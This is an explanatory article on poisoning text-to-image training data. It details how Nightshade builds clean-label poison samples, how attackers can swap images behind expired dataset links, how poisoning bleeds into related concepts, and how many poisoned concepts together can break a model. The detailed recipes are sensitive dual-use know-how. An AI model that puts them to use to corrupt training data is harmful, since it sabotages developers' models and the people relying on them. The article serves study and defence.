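# Prompt-specific poisoning of text-to-image training data

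## How image generators get their training data and where poison can enter

A text-to-image model draws pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. Much of this material comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes pictures there can slightly influence what a model learns. Data poisoning means deliberately putting doctored examples in the training data to change what the trained model does. Prompt-specific poisoning targets a single word or phrase, such as "dog" or "fantasy art", and tries to change what the model draws when a prompt includes it. Related attacks try to make a model reproduce a particular copyrighted picture or draw a logo that the prompt didn't request.

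### How the model ties words to pictures

Most image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-based models (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026, *MONET*). The attacks in this literature mostly target latent diffusion, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to reduce the computation needed for training.

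The first part is the image encoder, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). It turns a picture $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. With a shrink factor of 8, for example, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Most of the data in an image file is fine detail that viewers barely notice, and training on all of it wastes computation. A matching decoder turns the grid back into pixels at the end. The generator trains only on $z$, so if the encoder's output for a poisoned picture differs from what a person sees in it, the generator learns from the encoder's output.

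The second part, the text encoder $\tau$, turns the caption $y$ into a list of vectors. The third is the network that does the drawing, and its training consists of one exercise repeated an enormous number of times. The training program takes an image-caption pair, adds random noise to $z$, and has the network guess what noise it added. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

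Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution, and $t$ is a randomly chosen step between 1 and a maximum $T$ that sets how much noise is added. $z_t$ is the noisy grid at that step. $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs, noise draws and steps. Flow-based models predict a slightly different quantity, but they learn from the same pairs. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

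Words enter the network through cross-attention, which computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the locations in the noisy grid, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the caption's vectors; $d$ is the length of a key and is used only to keep the numbers in a sensible range. The model compares each location's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the words' values for that location. A patch that will become fur would give "dog" a large weight. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, identify this mechanism as the part of the model that aligns words with visual features. They also note that trainers normally keep the image and text encoders fixed, so poison changes only the drawing network.

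Newer designs differ somewhat. The model in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) also has frozen encoders, but it processes the caption and picture together in joint self-attention, where every element can attend to every other. It can be poisoned in the same way, because the loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true. If enough training pairs match the word "dog" with the encoded form of a cat, the network learns to draw cats when the prompt mentions dogs, because doing so lowers its loss.

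### From web page to training set

LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit group LAION, is the best-documented route from the web to an image generator, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, began with Common Crawl, a public archive whose roughly monthly snapshots each hold about three billion web pages. They searched the pages for images with alt text, a short description that a page's author adds for screen readers and for when the image fails to load, and used that text as the caption. They then downloaded the images and applied an alignment filter. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, scored how well each caption fitted its image, and they dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26. Just under 6 billion of about 50 billion pairs remained.

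LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the dataset is a list of links to images with their alt text, and that LAION discarded its own copies of the images. Anyone who wants to train on the data has to download the images again, and LAION suggests a tool called img2dataset for this. Months or years can therefore pass between when the curators looked at a picture and when a trainer downloads it.

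Trainers then filter further. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a common order in which trainers first remove broken and undersized files, then pairs with poor alignment or aesthetic scores, then duplicates. To build *MONET*, an open dataset drawn largely from LAION and a similar collection called COYO, Aubin and colleagues removed every LAION and COYO image that was smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or scored below 5.0 on a model that predicts how attractive people would find it. Those two filters reduced about 2.8 billion images to 91 million. The later steps, which included safety checks, duplicate removal, a blocklist of stock-photo sites, and a watermark detector, removed far fewer. Of the 2.1 billion images in LAION's English part, 46.3 million remained after all the filtering, or about one in 45.

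Such heavy filtering makes it harder to slip in a few poisoned pictures, though the two filters that removed the most images measure size and visual appeal and don't check for tampering. A large, finished illustration without a visible watermark probably has a much better chance of getting through than the average web image. Other pipelines also remove a smaller share of images. MOSS-Image's developers removed only duplicates and AI-generated pictures, beyond whatever its source datasets had already filtered, and kept about 3 billion of 5 billion images. *WeLM-Image* (2026) reports cutting about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion, and *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports cutting roughly 10 billion pairs to 1.3 billion.

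Duplicate removal also limits poisoners. LAION-5B held an estimated 700 million duplicates, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Curators now look for duplicates with image fingerprints and with copy-detection networks that recognise cropped or flipped copies. In a careful pipeline, a poisoner who uploads one doctored picture a hundred times therefore adds only one sample.

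The last common stage is re-captioning, in which a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and produces text, writes new captions to replace the ones from the web. Some web captions may stay in use. When an image has both kinds of caption, MOSS-Image's training uses the original a fifth of the time. The pipeline in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) keeps some data with raw web captions and runs alignment filters over it.

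The way a developer trains on the finished set also matters. Training from scratch starts with random weights and is expensive. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Nightshade* introduced the best-known attack of this kind, put the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 GPU-hours, or about $600,000. Many developers therefore prefer continued training, which updates an existing model on newly collected data. Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 was developed from version 0.9 this way. Both methods produce a base model that all users share. Fine-tuning is done on a much smaller scale, with one person training a private copy of a public model on perhaps 10 to 20 pictures by a single artist to imitate the style. Protective tools such as Glaze and Mist target this kind of fine-tuning, where the artist may have treated most or all of the pictures the imitator uses. Poison aimed at a base model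 has to compete with a mass of clean images, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in the other.

### Dirty labels, clean labels and backdoors

A poison sample is an image-caption pair that an attacker places in the training data to change the model. If the attacker wants prompts for "dog" to produce cats, "cat" is the destination concept.

The simple method, dirty-label poison, pairs a photograph of a cat with a caption such as "a dog running in snow". The mismatch is obvious to anyone who sees both the image and the caption, but visitors to a web page seldom see alt text. A clean-label sample pairs what looks like an ordinary picture of a dog with a caption that mentions a dog. The attacker has added a perturbation, a change to the pixels too small to notice easily, that makes the image encoder's output resemble its output for a cat. The drawing network trains on that output,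 so it learns much the same association as it would from the dirty-label pair.

Dirty-label poison depends on the false caption still being attached to the image at training. Clean-label poison can work even with a correct caption, but the attacker has to compute the perturbation against a particular encoder, and the victim may use a different one.

Both differ from the backdoors in much of the earlier research on diffusion models. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, often an odd string that ordinary users never type, and then generates what the attacker chose. Several such attacks assume that the attacker can alter the training loss or the diffusion steps, and so is the trainer or has broken into the trainer's systems. Shan and colleagues assume an outsider who can only add some image-caption pairs to the data, and whose poison affects everyday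 prompts. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Ding and colleagues point to a copyright attack that plants its trigger, a long descriptive prompt, without changing the training process.

### How an outsider gets images into the data

The ordinary way to get poisoned images into a training set is to post them on a website, write the alt text, and wait for a crawler. This costs an artist almost nothing, but the artist cannot know which pages the next dataset will include or which images its filters will keep.

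*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove most of that guesswork. An attacker can use a published list of links to see exactly which addresses future trainers will visit. Some of those addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. The attacker buys such a domain and serves a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives it. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the curator and the trainer get different views of the same link.

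At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 40,000 and 75,000 images respectively. For $1,000 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues also bought a few domains in each of ten datasets and logged the traffic without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

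The buyer of a lapsed domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which stay fixed in the list. The attacker can partly work around this by choosing domains by caption. To corrupt "dog", for example, they can look for lapsed sites that once hosted dog photographs. The swap also happens after the curators' alignment check, so the published CLIP score still describes the old picture. A trainer has a fair chance of catching a crude mismatch only by recomputing the scores instead of relying on the list.

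To test the effect, the team replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The experiment shows that swapped images can influence a model trained at this scale, but because CLIP doesn't generate images, it doesn't show how many would be needed to poison a generator. The team also looked for signs that anyone had used the method in a real attack and found none. The only domain that fit the pattern belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request.

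They proposed that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each original image, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes. The downloader then discards any file that doesn't match its hash. In response, publishers added SHA-256 hashes to six of the datasets, including four of LAION's, and img2dataset now has an option to check them. When LAION (2024) reissued its collection as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links, it pointed to hashes it had computed in early 2023 because of this research. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes when the authors updated it.

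A hash check also discards usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, and a strict check rejects those harmless changes along with the malicious ones. A trainer short of data therefore has a reason to leave the option off. A matching hash also shows only that a picture has not changed since the curator fetched it, so an artist's picture that was already poisoned at that point will pass the check.

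Some recent datasets avoid the link problem by hosting the images themselves. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) hosts 100 million training images from Flickr and Wikimedia, mainly because dead links make research hard to reproduce. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) noted explicitly that other people can change what an open-web link leads to. They also waited two weeks before taking in images from Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist, so that volunteer moderators could review new uploads. Hosting stops attackers from using expired domains to poison those collections, but it doesn't stop someone from uploading a doctored picture to Flickr under a free licence. Moderators are also unlikely to spot a perturbation designed to be invisible. Link lists are still in use as well, and MOSS-Image's corpus draws on one, Re-LAION.

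Poison can reach the training data, but researchers disagree about its effect. Shan and colleagues hold that about a hundred well-made samples can corrupt a concept, and that this gives artists a fair defence against scrapers who ignore their opt-outs. Sceptics argue that real pipelines weaken the poison. Part of their case comes from Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Shan's. They write in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that captioning models overwrite dirty labels and that clean-label poison computed for one model probably has little effect on others.

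## The case that about a hundred images can corrupt a concept

Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago posted *Nightshade* in October 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. At the time, most people assumed that image generators were trained on too much data to poison. The assumption came mainly from research on classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. According to *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the Nightshade work, an attacker typically has to control more than 5% of the training data to plant a backdoor in a classifier and about 20% to make it generally unreliable. One backdoor attack on a diffusion model needed half the dataset. For a generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, even 1% means millions of doctored images.

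There was already evidence against this belief from a related kind of model. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs to which they had added three doctored ones. About 40% of the time, the trained model gave one particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. However, the attack only had to change the label of that one picture, which was itself in the poisoned data. Changing what a generator draws every time someone types "dog" is a much larger change, and nobody had shown that a small number of samples could do it.

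### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues argue that a poisoner who wants to corrupt "dog" only has to outweigh the pictures from which the model learns about dogs, not the whole dataset. Those pictures make up a very small part of the data, a property the researchers call concept sparsity.

"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" measured how often individual concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with about 600 million image-caption pairs. The captions contained 22,833 different valid English words, and the paper treated each noun as a concept. Over 92% of the concepts were each linked to less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. Words often used in Midjourney prompts were not much more common. "Night" appeared in 0.22% of captions, "dragon" in 0.049% and "alien" in 0.0087%, or about 52,000 pairs.

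Counting only the word "dog" misses pictures that teach the model about dogs under another name, such as "puppy". The team therefore also counted related words. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn each word into a vector, and treated two words as related if the distance between their vectors was less than 4.8, a threshold they based on the distances between known synonyms. By this second count, over 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the data, or 1.2 million pairs.

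The second count is much higher for some words and barely higher for others. "Sculpture" rises from 0.032% to 0.98%, and "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%, which is nearly 20 million pairs, but "fantasy" rises only from 0.040% to 0.047%. A word can therefore be rare in captions even when the training data contains plenty of clean images of what it names.

Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a paper on planting logos in generated images, describes adding a phrase like "4K, high quality" only to the captions of poisoned pictures. The method relies on phrases that are rare in the training captions but common in users' prompts, so few clean pictures counteract the poisoned ones and many users still trigger the attack.

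Concept sparsity explains only part of the result. If an attacker adds 100 poison images to a concept with 240,000 clean ones, the clean images still outnumber them 2,400 to one. If each poison image had the same influence as a clean one, sparsity would reduce the number needed from millions to perhaps hundreds of thousands. The rest of the reduction must come from how the attacker makes the poison and how the trainer uses the data.

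### A baseline of mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues first tried plain dirty-label poisoning. To turn "dog" into "cat", they paired pictures that showed cats and no dogs with captions that mentioned dogs but not cats.

They attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects from the COCO image dataset, 20 historical art styles and 10 digital art styles. They did this in two training settings:

- **Training from scratch.** They trained a latent diffusion model on 1 million pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset. Each run took eight days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.
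- **Continued training.** They updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 pairs sampled from LAION. (An appendix to the paper gives 50,000.)

In the model trained from scratch, the attack with 500 poison samples succeeded 77% of the time according to a CLIP classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000 samples, the figures were 92% and 98%. These results fit the concept sparsity argument well. Although 500 poison samples were only 0.05% of the whole training set, they amounted to about one for every four or five clean images related to the concept, since each concept had an average of 2,260.

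The existing models were harder to corrupt because they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images. With 500 poison samples, the example images from SDXL showed only weak effects. Across the three models, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time with 750 samples and more than 90% with 1,000.

Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture while an object takes up only part of it. Among the 15 objects compared, rarer ones were easier to corrupt. A count that included related words predicted this better than a count of the object's name alone.

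The mislabelling attack has two practical problems. Scrapers collect only some of what artists post, so an attack that needs 1,000 samples in the training set may need many more on the web. The mismatch between picture and caption is also easy for a reviewer or an alignment filter to detect. The team tried to solve the second problem with the method behind Glaze, their earlier tool against style imitation. This method makes small changes to a picture's pixels to shift its encoded form. The attack still needed about 800 samples, hardly better than mislabelling.

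### How Nightshade makes a poison sample

Nightshade keeps the pixel changes but is much more selective about the captions and pictures it uses. To turn "dog" into "cat", for example, an attacker needs a pool of ordinary captioned pictures of dogs (the target), a destination concept (cats), and an open model to compute with.

**Choosing the caption.** The attacker runs every caption in the pool through the open model's text encoder, does the same with the word "dog", and computes the cosine similarity between each caption's vector $u$ and the word's vector $v$:

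$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. "A photo of a dog" scores high, while a caption that mentions a dog in passing scores lower. The attacker keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring captions and picks from them at random, so that a defender can't repeat the procedure and get the same list. Suppose our sample gets the caption "a photo of a dog". Re-captioning would undo this choice.

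The attacker then prompts the open model with "a photo of a cat" many times and keeps the results, which the paper calls anchor images. For an art style, the prompt is "a painting in style of" followed by the style's name. Real photographs of cats would also contain sofas, gardens and hands. A generated cat is close to the model's representation of a typical cat, so the anchors resemble one another in the features the model uses.

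**Disguising the cat as a dog.** At this point, the attacker could pair the generated cat with the dog caption, but the mismatch would be obvious. Instead, they go back to the real photograph $x$ that originally came with the caption, and search for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the dog photograph look like the anchor $x_a$ to the model:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\, 0\right)$$

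$F$ is the model's feature extractor, which in a latent diffusion model is the image encoder. The first term is the squared distance between the encoded dog and the encoded cat, so reducing it moves the dog's encoding closer to the cat's. The second term limits how much the picture visibly changes. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using features that an image-recognition network computes from them. The second term is zero while the change stays below the budget $p$, and above that it grows at a rate set by $\alpha$.

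Shan and colleagues used $p = 0.07$, cropped the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, and ran 500 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method. Each picture took an average of 94 seconds on an Nvidia Titan RTX GPU, so making 100 takes about 2.6 hours. The attacker uses a different anchor for each caption.

The finished sample is a clean-label pair. It consists of an ordinary-looking photograph of a dog and the correct caption "a photo of a dog", but the photograph's encoded form is close to that of a cat photograph. With enough such samples in the training data, a user who asks for "a large dog driving a car" gets an image of a cat.

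### Why consistent samples can outweigh clean ones

The disguise probably doesn't make the poison stronger. The perturbed dog image's encoding can at best match the anchor's, so the image can work no better than the generated cat openly paired with the dog caption. The Glaze-based version also disguised its poison but needed about 800 samples. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the choice of captions and anchors.

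Shan and colleagues attribute the small number of images needed to the variety in clean data. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, background, lighting and caption, so each captioned photograph changes the model's weights in a somewhat different direction, and many of these changes cancel out. Nightshade's samples all have captions focused on "dog" and encodings close to that of a typical cat image, so their changes add up.

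A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each of $N$ samples changes the weights by a vector of length $s$, and that the average cosine similarity between two of these vectors is $c$. The length of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\,c}$$

If 100 poison samples all push in exactly the same direction, $c$ is 1 and their total is $100s$. If 10,000 clean samples push in unrelated directions, $c$ is 0 and their total is also $100s$. But if the clean samples' directions are even slightly aligned, with $c = 0.01$, their total rises to about $1{,}005s$, ten times the poison's. Real pictures of dogs have things in common, so consistency alone probably doesn't let 100 poison samples outweigh an unlimited number of clean ones.

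Continued training probably helps the attacker in another way. An already trained model draws dogs well, so another clean picture of a dog changes it little. A poison sample conflicts with what the model has learned, so it produces a larger error and a larger correction.

### Results for a single concept

To test the attack, the team asked each poisoned model for "a photo of" the target, or a painting in the target style, and generated 1,000 images. A CLIP classifier assigned each image to one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack success rate was the share of images classified as anything other than the requested concept. Unpoisoned models scored below 8%.

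The team also recruited 185 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and showed each person 20 images. The participants used a five-point scale to rate how accurately the prompt described each image, and either of the two lowest ratings counted as a success for the attacker.

Neither measure requires the destination concept to appear, so an attack on "dog" counts as successful even if the model produces a handbag or an unrecognisable shape. The example images show dogs turning into cats and cars turning into cows, but the percentages measure how often the model failed to draw the requested thing.

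Nightshade succeeded about 70–80% of the time with 50 poison samples, and more than 84% of the time on all four models with 200. The figure of about a hundred comes from SDXL, where 100 samples gave a success rate of 85% by the CLIP measure. The dirty-label attack needed more than five times as many. Some targets took fewer than 100, and Shan reports that 50 were very likely enough to turn "car" into "cow" on SDXL.

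The success rate also understates the damage, because poisoned models sometimes generated the requested object with obvious defects, such as a dog with six legs. Among images the classifier had accepted as correct, participants judged 40% usable after 25 poison samples and 20% after 50, so a user would notice a problem well before most prompts for a dog produced a cat.

These numbers come from tests in which the attacker computed the poison with the feature extractor of the model under attack. This is possible for a public model like SDXL but usually not for a closed one like Midjourney. When the team computed the poison on a different model, the success rate fell but stayed fairly high.

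The updates were also small. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, as it does in LAION-Aesthetic, an update of 100,000 pairs includes about 100 that mention dogs. A hundred poison samples would roughly equal the clean dog pictures in the update, not counting puppies and other related pictures. The tests show that a small amount of poison can override what a model learned earlier from hundreds of thousands of pictures. But 100 samples might not be enough in a much larger update, since the team also found that an attack needs more poison when there are more clean pictures of the concept.

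The attack also worked on more complex prompts. For each concept, the team wrote more than 300 prompts that put the target in a new place ("a dog in Amazon rainforest"), showed it from another angle, drew it in an artist's style, or changed one of its properties ("a blue dog"). They ran these on SDXL after poisoning it with 200 samples. The success rate was 89–91% for every type of prompt, compared with 91% for "a photo of a dog" and its equivalents. Very long prompts didn't prevent the attack.

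Shan and colleagues also examined a poisoned model using cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture is connected to a word in the prompt. Ding and colleagues, who used the same technique, explain that a word's map is the average of the model's cross-attention layers over all the steps of generation, shown as a greyscale picture that is brightest where the connection is strongest. In a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2, the map for "hat" showed the outline of a hat. After the model was poisoned with 200 samples that linked "hat" to "banana", the map showed a banana. Similarly, the map for "handbag" showed a fork after the team linked those two words.

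The maps suggest that the model has learned a new meaning for the word. If the poison had only damaged image quality, the maps would more likely be blurred or scattered. Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments that included turning "bird" into "chandelier". They say a single attack teaches the model one wrong link between a word and a set of visual features, while many attacks at once distort links throughout the model.

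### Spread to related words

Shan and colleagues found that the damage from poisoning a word spreads to words with similar meanings, an effect they call bleed-through. A company therefore couldn't get around poison aimed at "dog" by quietly replacing the word with "big puppy" in users' prompts.

To measure how poisoning one concept affects others, the researchers poisoned concepts in SDXL and tested 1,999 others at various distances from the target in the model's text space. In that space, "dog" is 1.9 from "puppy", 3.5 from "husky" and 6.2 from "wolf". The table gives the average attack success rate, as measured by CLIP.

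| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

(The target's 96% at 200 samples is higher than the 91% in the prompt tests, perhaps because the two averages cover different concepts.)

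An attack on "dog" damages the five closest concepts almost as much as "dog" itself, and the next 13 are also badly affected. Even at distances of 6 to 9 from "dog", more than half of the images are wrong after 300 samples. Beyond a distance of 9, which covers most of the vocabulary, the error rate is no higher than a clean model's.

Distance in the text space doesn't always predict which other prompts will fail. When the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on "a dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. "Dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the text space, but the damage probably spread because real captions about fantasy art often mention dragons, so the poison samples train those words too. Prompts for a chair, an ordinary castle and a Van Gogh painting still worked. The evidence is a set of example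 images, so it shows that the damage can spread this way but not how often it does.

Bleed-through helps an artist who wants to discourage scraping, because it makes the poison harder to avoid, but it is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), a separate team from the Chicago group, studied this second kind of attacker in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Their attacker fine-tunes a model and offers it to others, hoping that a company will use it without noticing anything wrong. The attacker wants a harmless prompt, such as "a photo of a cat", to produce a hateful meme while every other prompt works normally.

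The attack worked with only five to 20 poison samples, but that is weak evidence of how much poison a scraper would have to pick up. The attacker controlled the fine-tuning and trained on the same few pictures 40 times, with no clean data to offset them.

Hiding the attack was harder. After the team used 20 samples to link "cat" to an antisemitic caricature in Stable Diffusion 2, prompts for dogs, airplanes and trucks also produced pictures resembling the caricature. The model's general image quality fell too. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rose from 40.4 to 91.9, on a scale that compares a model's images with real ones and where lower is better. A company that ran routine quality checks would have a good chance of noticing.

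Wu, Yu and colleagues explained the spread in much the same way as the Chicago group, but measured similarity differently. They used the clean model to generate 100 images of each concept and compared them. The more a concept's images resembled those of the target, the more the poison affected it. Even trucks and cats were fairly similar by this measure, scoring about 60%, which may be why the damage spread so widely. Because the two teams used different attacks and different measures, their agreement makes it more likely that bleed-through is a general feature of these models.

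Adding one clean picture of a dog, captioned "a photo of a dog", to the 20 poison samples limited the spread. The dog prompt worked again, and the FID score fell to 49.4. Airplanes and trucks also recovered, while "cat" still produced the caricature. The clean picture had to be of something close to the target. With ten pictures of cartoon cars instead, prompts for dogs still produced the caricature. An attacker knows which concept is poisoned and can choose a suitable picture, but a company repairing the model would first have to identify the poisoned concept.

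## How many small poisonings together can break a whole model

Poisoning one word damages the model's images for that word and closely related ones but leaves most of the vocabulary unaffected. Shan and colleagues found that when hundreds of words are poisoned at once, the model gradually loses the ability to draw even things that no attacker targeted. They call this model implosion. Ding and colleagues, from the same Chicago group, distinguish implosion, which can happen in a single round of training, from model collapse, the decline that sets in when a model trains repeatedly on its own output.

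### The SDXL experiment

Shan and colleagues updated SDXL on data containing 100 Nightshade samples for each of 100, 250 or 500 concepts. They then measured the model's general performance in two ways. The alignment score is the CLIP similarity between a generated image and its prompt, and higher is better. The other measure is FID, on which lower is better. To compute it, an image-recognition network turns every real and generated picture into a vector, and

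$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures. For comparison, the team included AttnGAN, an older text-to-image generator from 2017, and a program that outputs random noise.

| Generator | Poisoned concepts | Alignment score | FID |
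|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse than the 2017 model on both alignment and FID. Noise scores 0.20 for alignment, so the clean model's advantage over noise was 0.13, which fell to 0.01 after 500 concepts were poisoned. The FID for noise looks surprisingly low, since Wu, Yu and colleagues measured 91.9 for a poisoned model that still drew recognisable pictures. FID values from different teams are therefore probably not comparable.

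The abstract of the Nightshade paper says that "a moderate number of Nightshade attacks" can destabilise a model, but together those attacks use a lot of poison. At 100 samples each, attacks on 250 concepts take 25,000 poison images. The update set had 100,000 clean pairs, so one picture in five was poison. (With the 50,000 pairs that the paper's appendix gives, it would be one in three.) The attack on a single concept was surprising because 100 images were enough, but breaking the whole model took about 20% of the data, roughly the share that Shan's dissertation gives for making an ordinary classifier generally unreliable.

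The share needed may be lower in other settings. Shan and colleagues reported similar damage after poisoning 500 concepts in a model they trained from scratch on a million pairs. At 100 samples per concept, that is about 5% of the data.

The amount of poison needed to break a model also depends on whether the damage comes from the poison's share of the training data or its raw count. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets of 100,000 to 8 million images, of which 0% to 9.6% were unsafe, and found that the proportion of unsafe images, not their absolute count, determined how unsafe the output was. Unsafe images with accurate captions aren't poison, so this is only indirect evidence. But if implosion works the same way, an update ten times as large would need ten times as much poison, and artists may or may not be able to upload that much.

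### Training as the matching of two graphs

Shan and colleagues had no explanation for implosion. Ding and colleagues proposed one by replacing cross-attention with a simpler problem they could analyse, which they call supervised graph alignment. The problem involves two graphs, or networks of points joined by lines. Each point in the text graph is an encoded caption, and each point in the image graph is an encoded picture. The lines record how similar two captions or two pictures are. Training has to find a mapping from the text graph to the image graph, using image-caption pairs that show which points belong together.

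The task is easy when captions fit their pictures and when similar pictures have similar captions. Alignment Difficulty (AD) measures how far a training set $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ pairs departs from that:

$$AD(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{img:txt}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k} \left| D_{img}(x_i, x_k) - D_{txt}(y_i, y_k) \right|$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ its caption. $D_{img:txt}$ is the distance between a picture and its caption, $D_{img}$ between two pictures, and $D_{txt}$ between two captions. All three range from 0 to 1. The first sum, called feature AD, is the average mismatch within pairs. The second, structure AD, compares every pair with every other and grows when two pictures are alike but their captions differ, or the reverse. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two sums, and the researchers used 0.8 for their main results.

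To see how AD grows, suppose a dataset has four concepts (dog, hat, boat and lamp) with two pairs each, so $N = 8$. Distances are 0 within a concept and 1 between concepts. In the clean dataset, AD is 0. An attacker then replaces one dog picture with a picture that the encoder represents as a hat, but keeps the caption "dog".

One of the eight pairs is now mismatched, so feature AD is 1/8. The poison picture also differs from the remaining dog picture although their captions match, and it matches the two hat pictures although their captions differ. The formula counts each of these three conflicts twice, so structure AD is 6/64. The attacker then replaces a hat picture with a boat, a boat picture with a lamp and a lamp picture with a dog.

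| Poisoned concepts | Feature AD | Structure AD | AD ($\alpha = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.450 |

Ding and colleagues' theorem generalises this calculation. It holds that when clean concepts are well separated, there is a way of arranging the poison so that AD rises with the number of poisoned concepts, $C_P$. In the proof, each concept has $n$ pairs, the attacker replaces $m$ of them in each poisoned concept, and every poisoned concept has a different destination. AD is then at least

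$$C_P\left[\frac{\alpha m}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\,m\,(n-m)}{N^2}\right]$$

The proof keeps $m$ fixed, so poisoning more concepts also adds more poison. If the total $P = m C_P$ is fixed instead, the bound becomes $\frac{P}{N}\left[\alpha + 4(1-\alpha)\frac{n-m}{N}\right]$. Spreading the same poison over more concepts changes only the last fraction, which is tiny in a dataset with thousands of concepts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that 25,000 samples do more harm when spread across 250 concepts than across 25.

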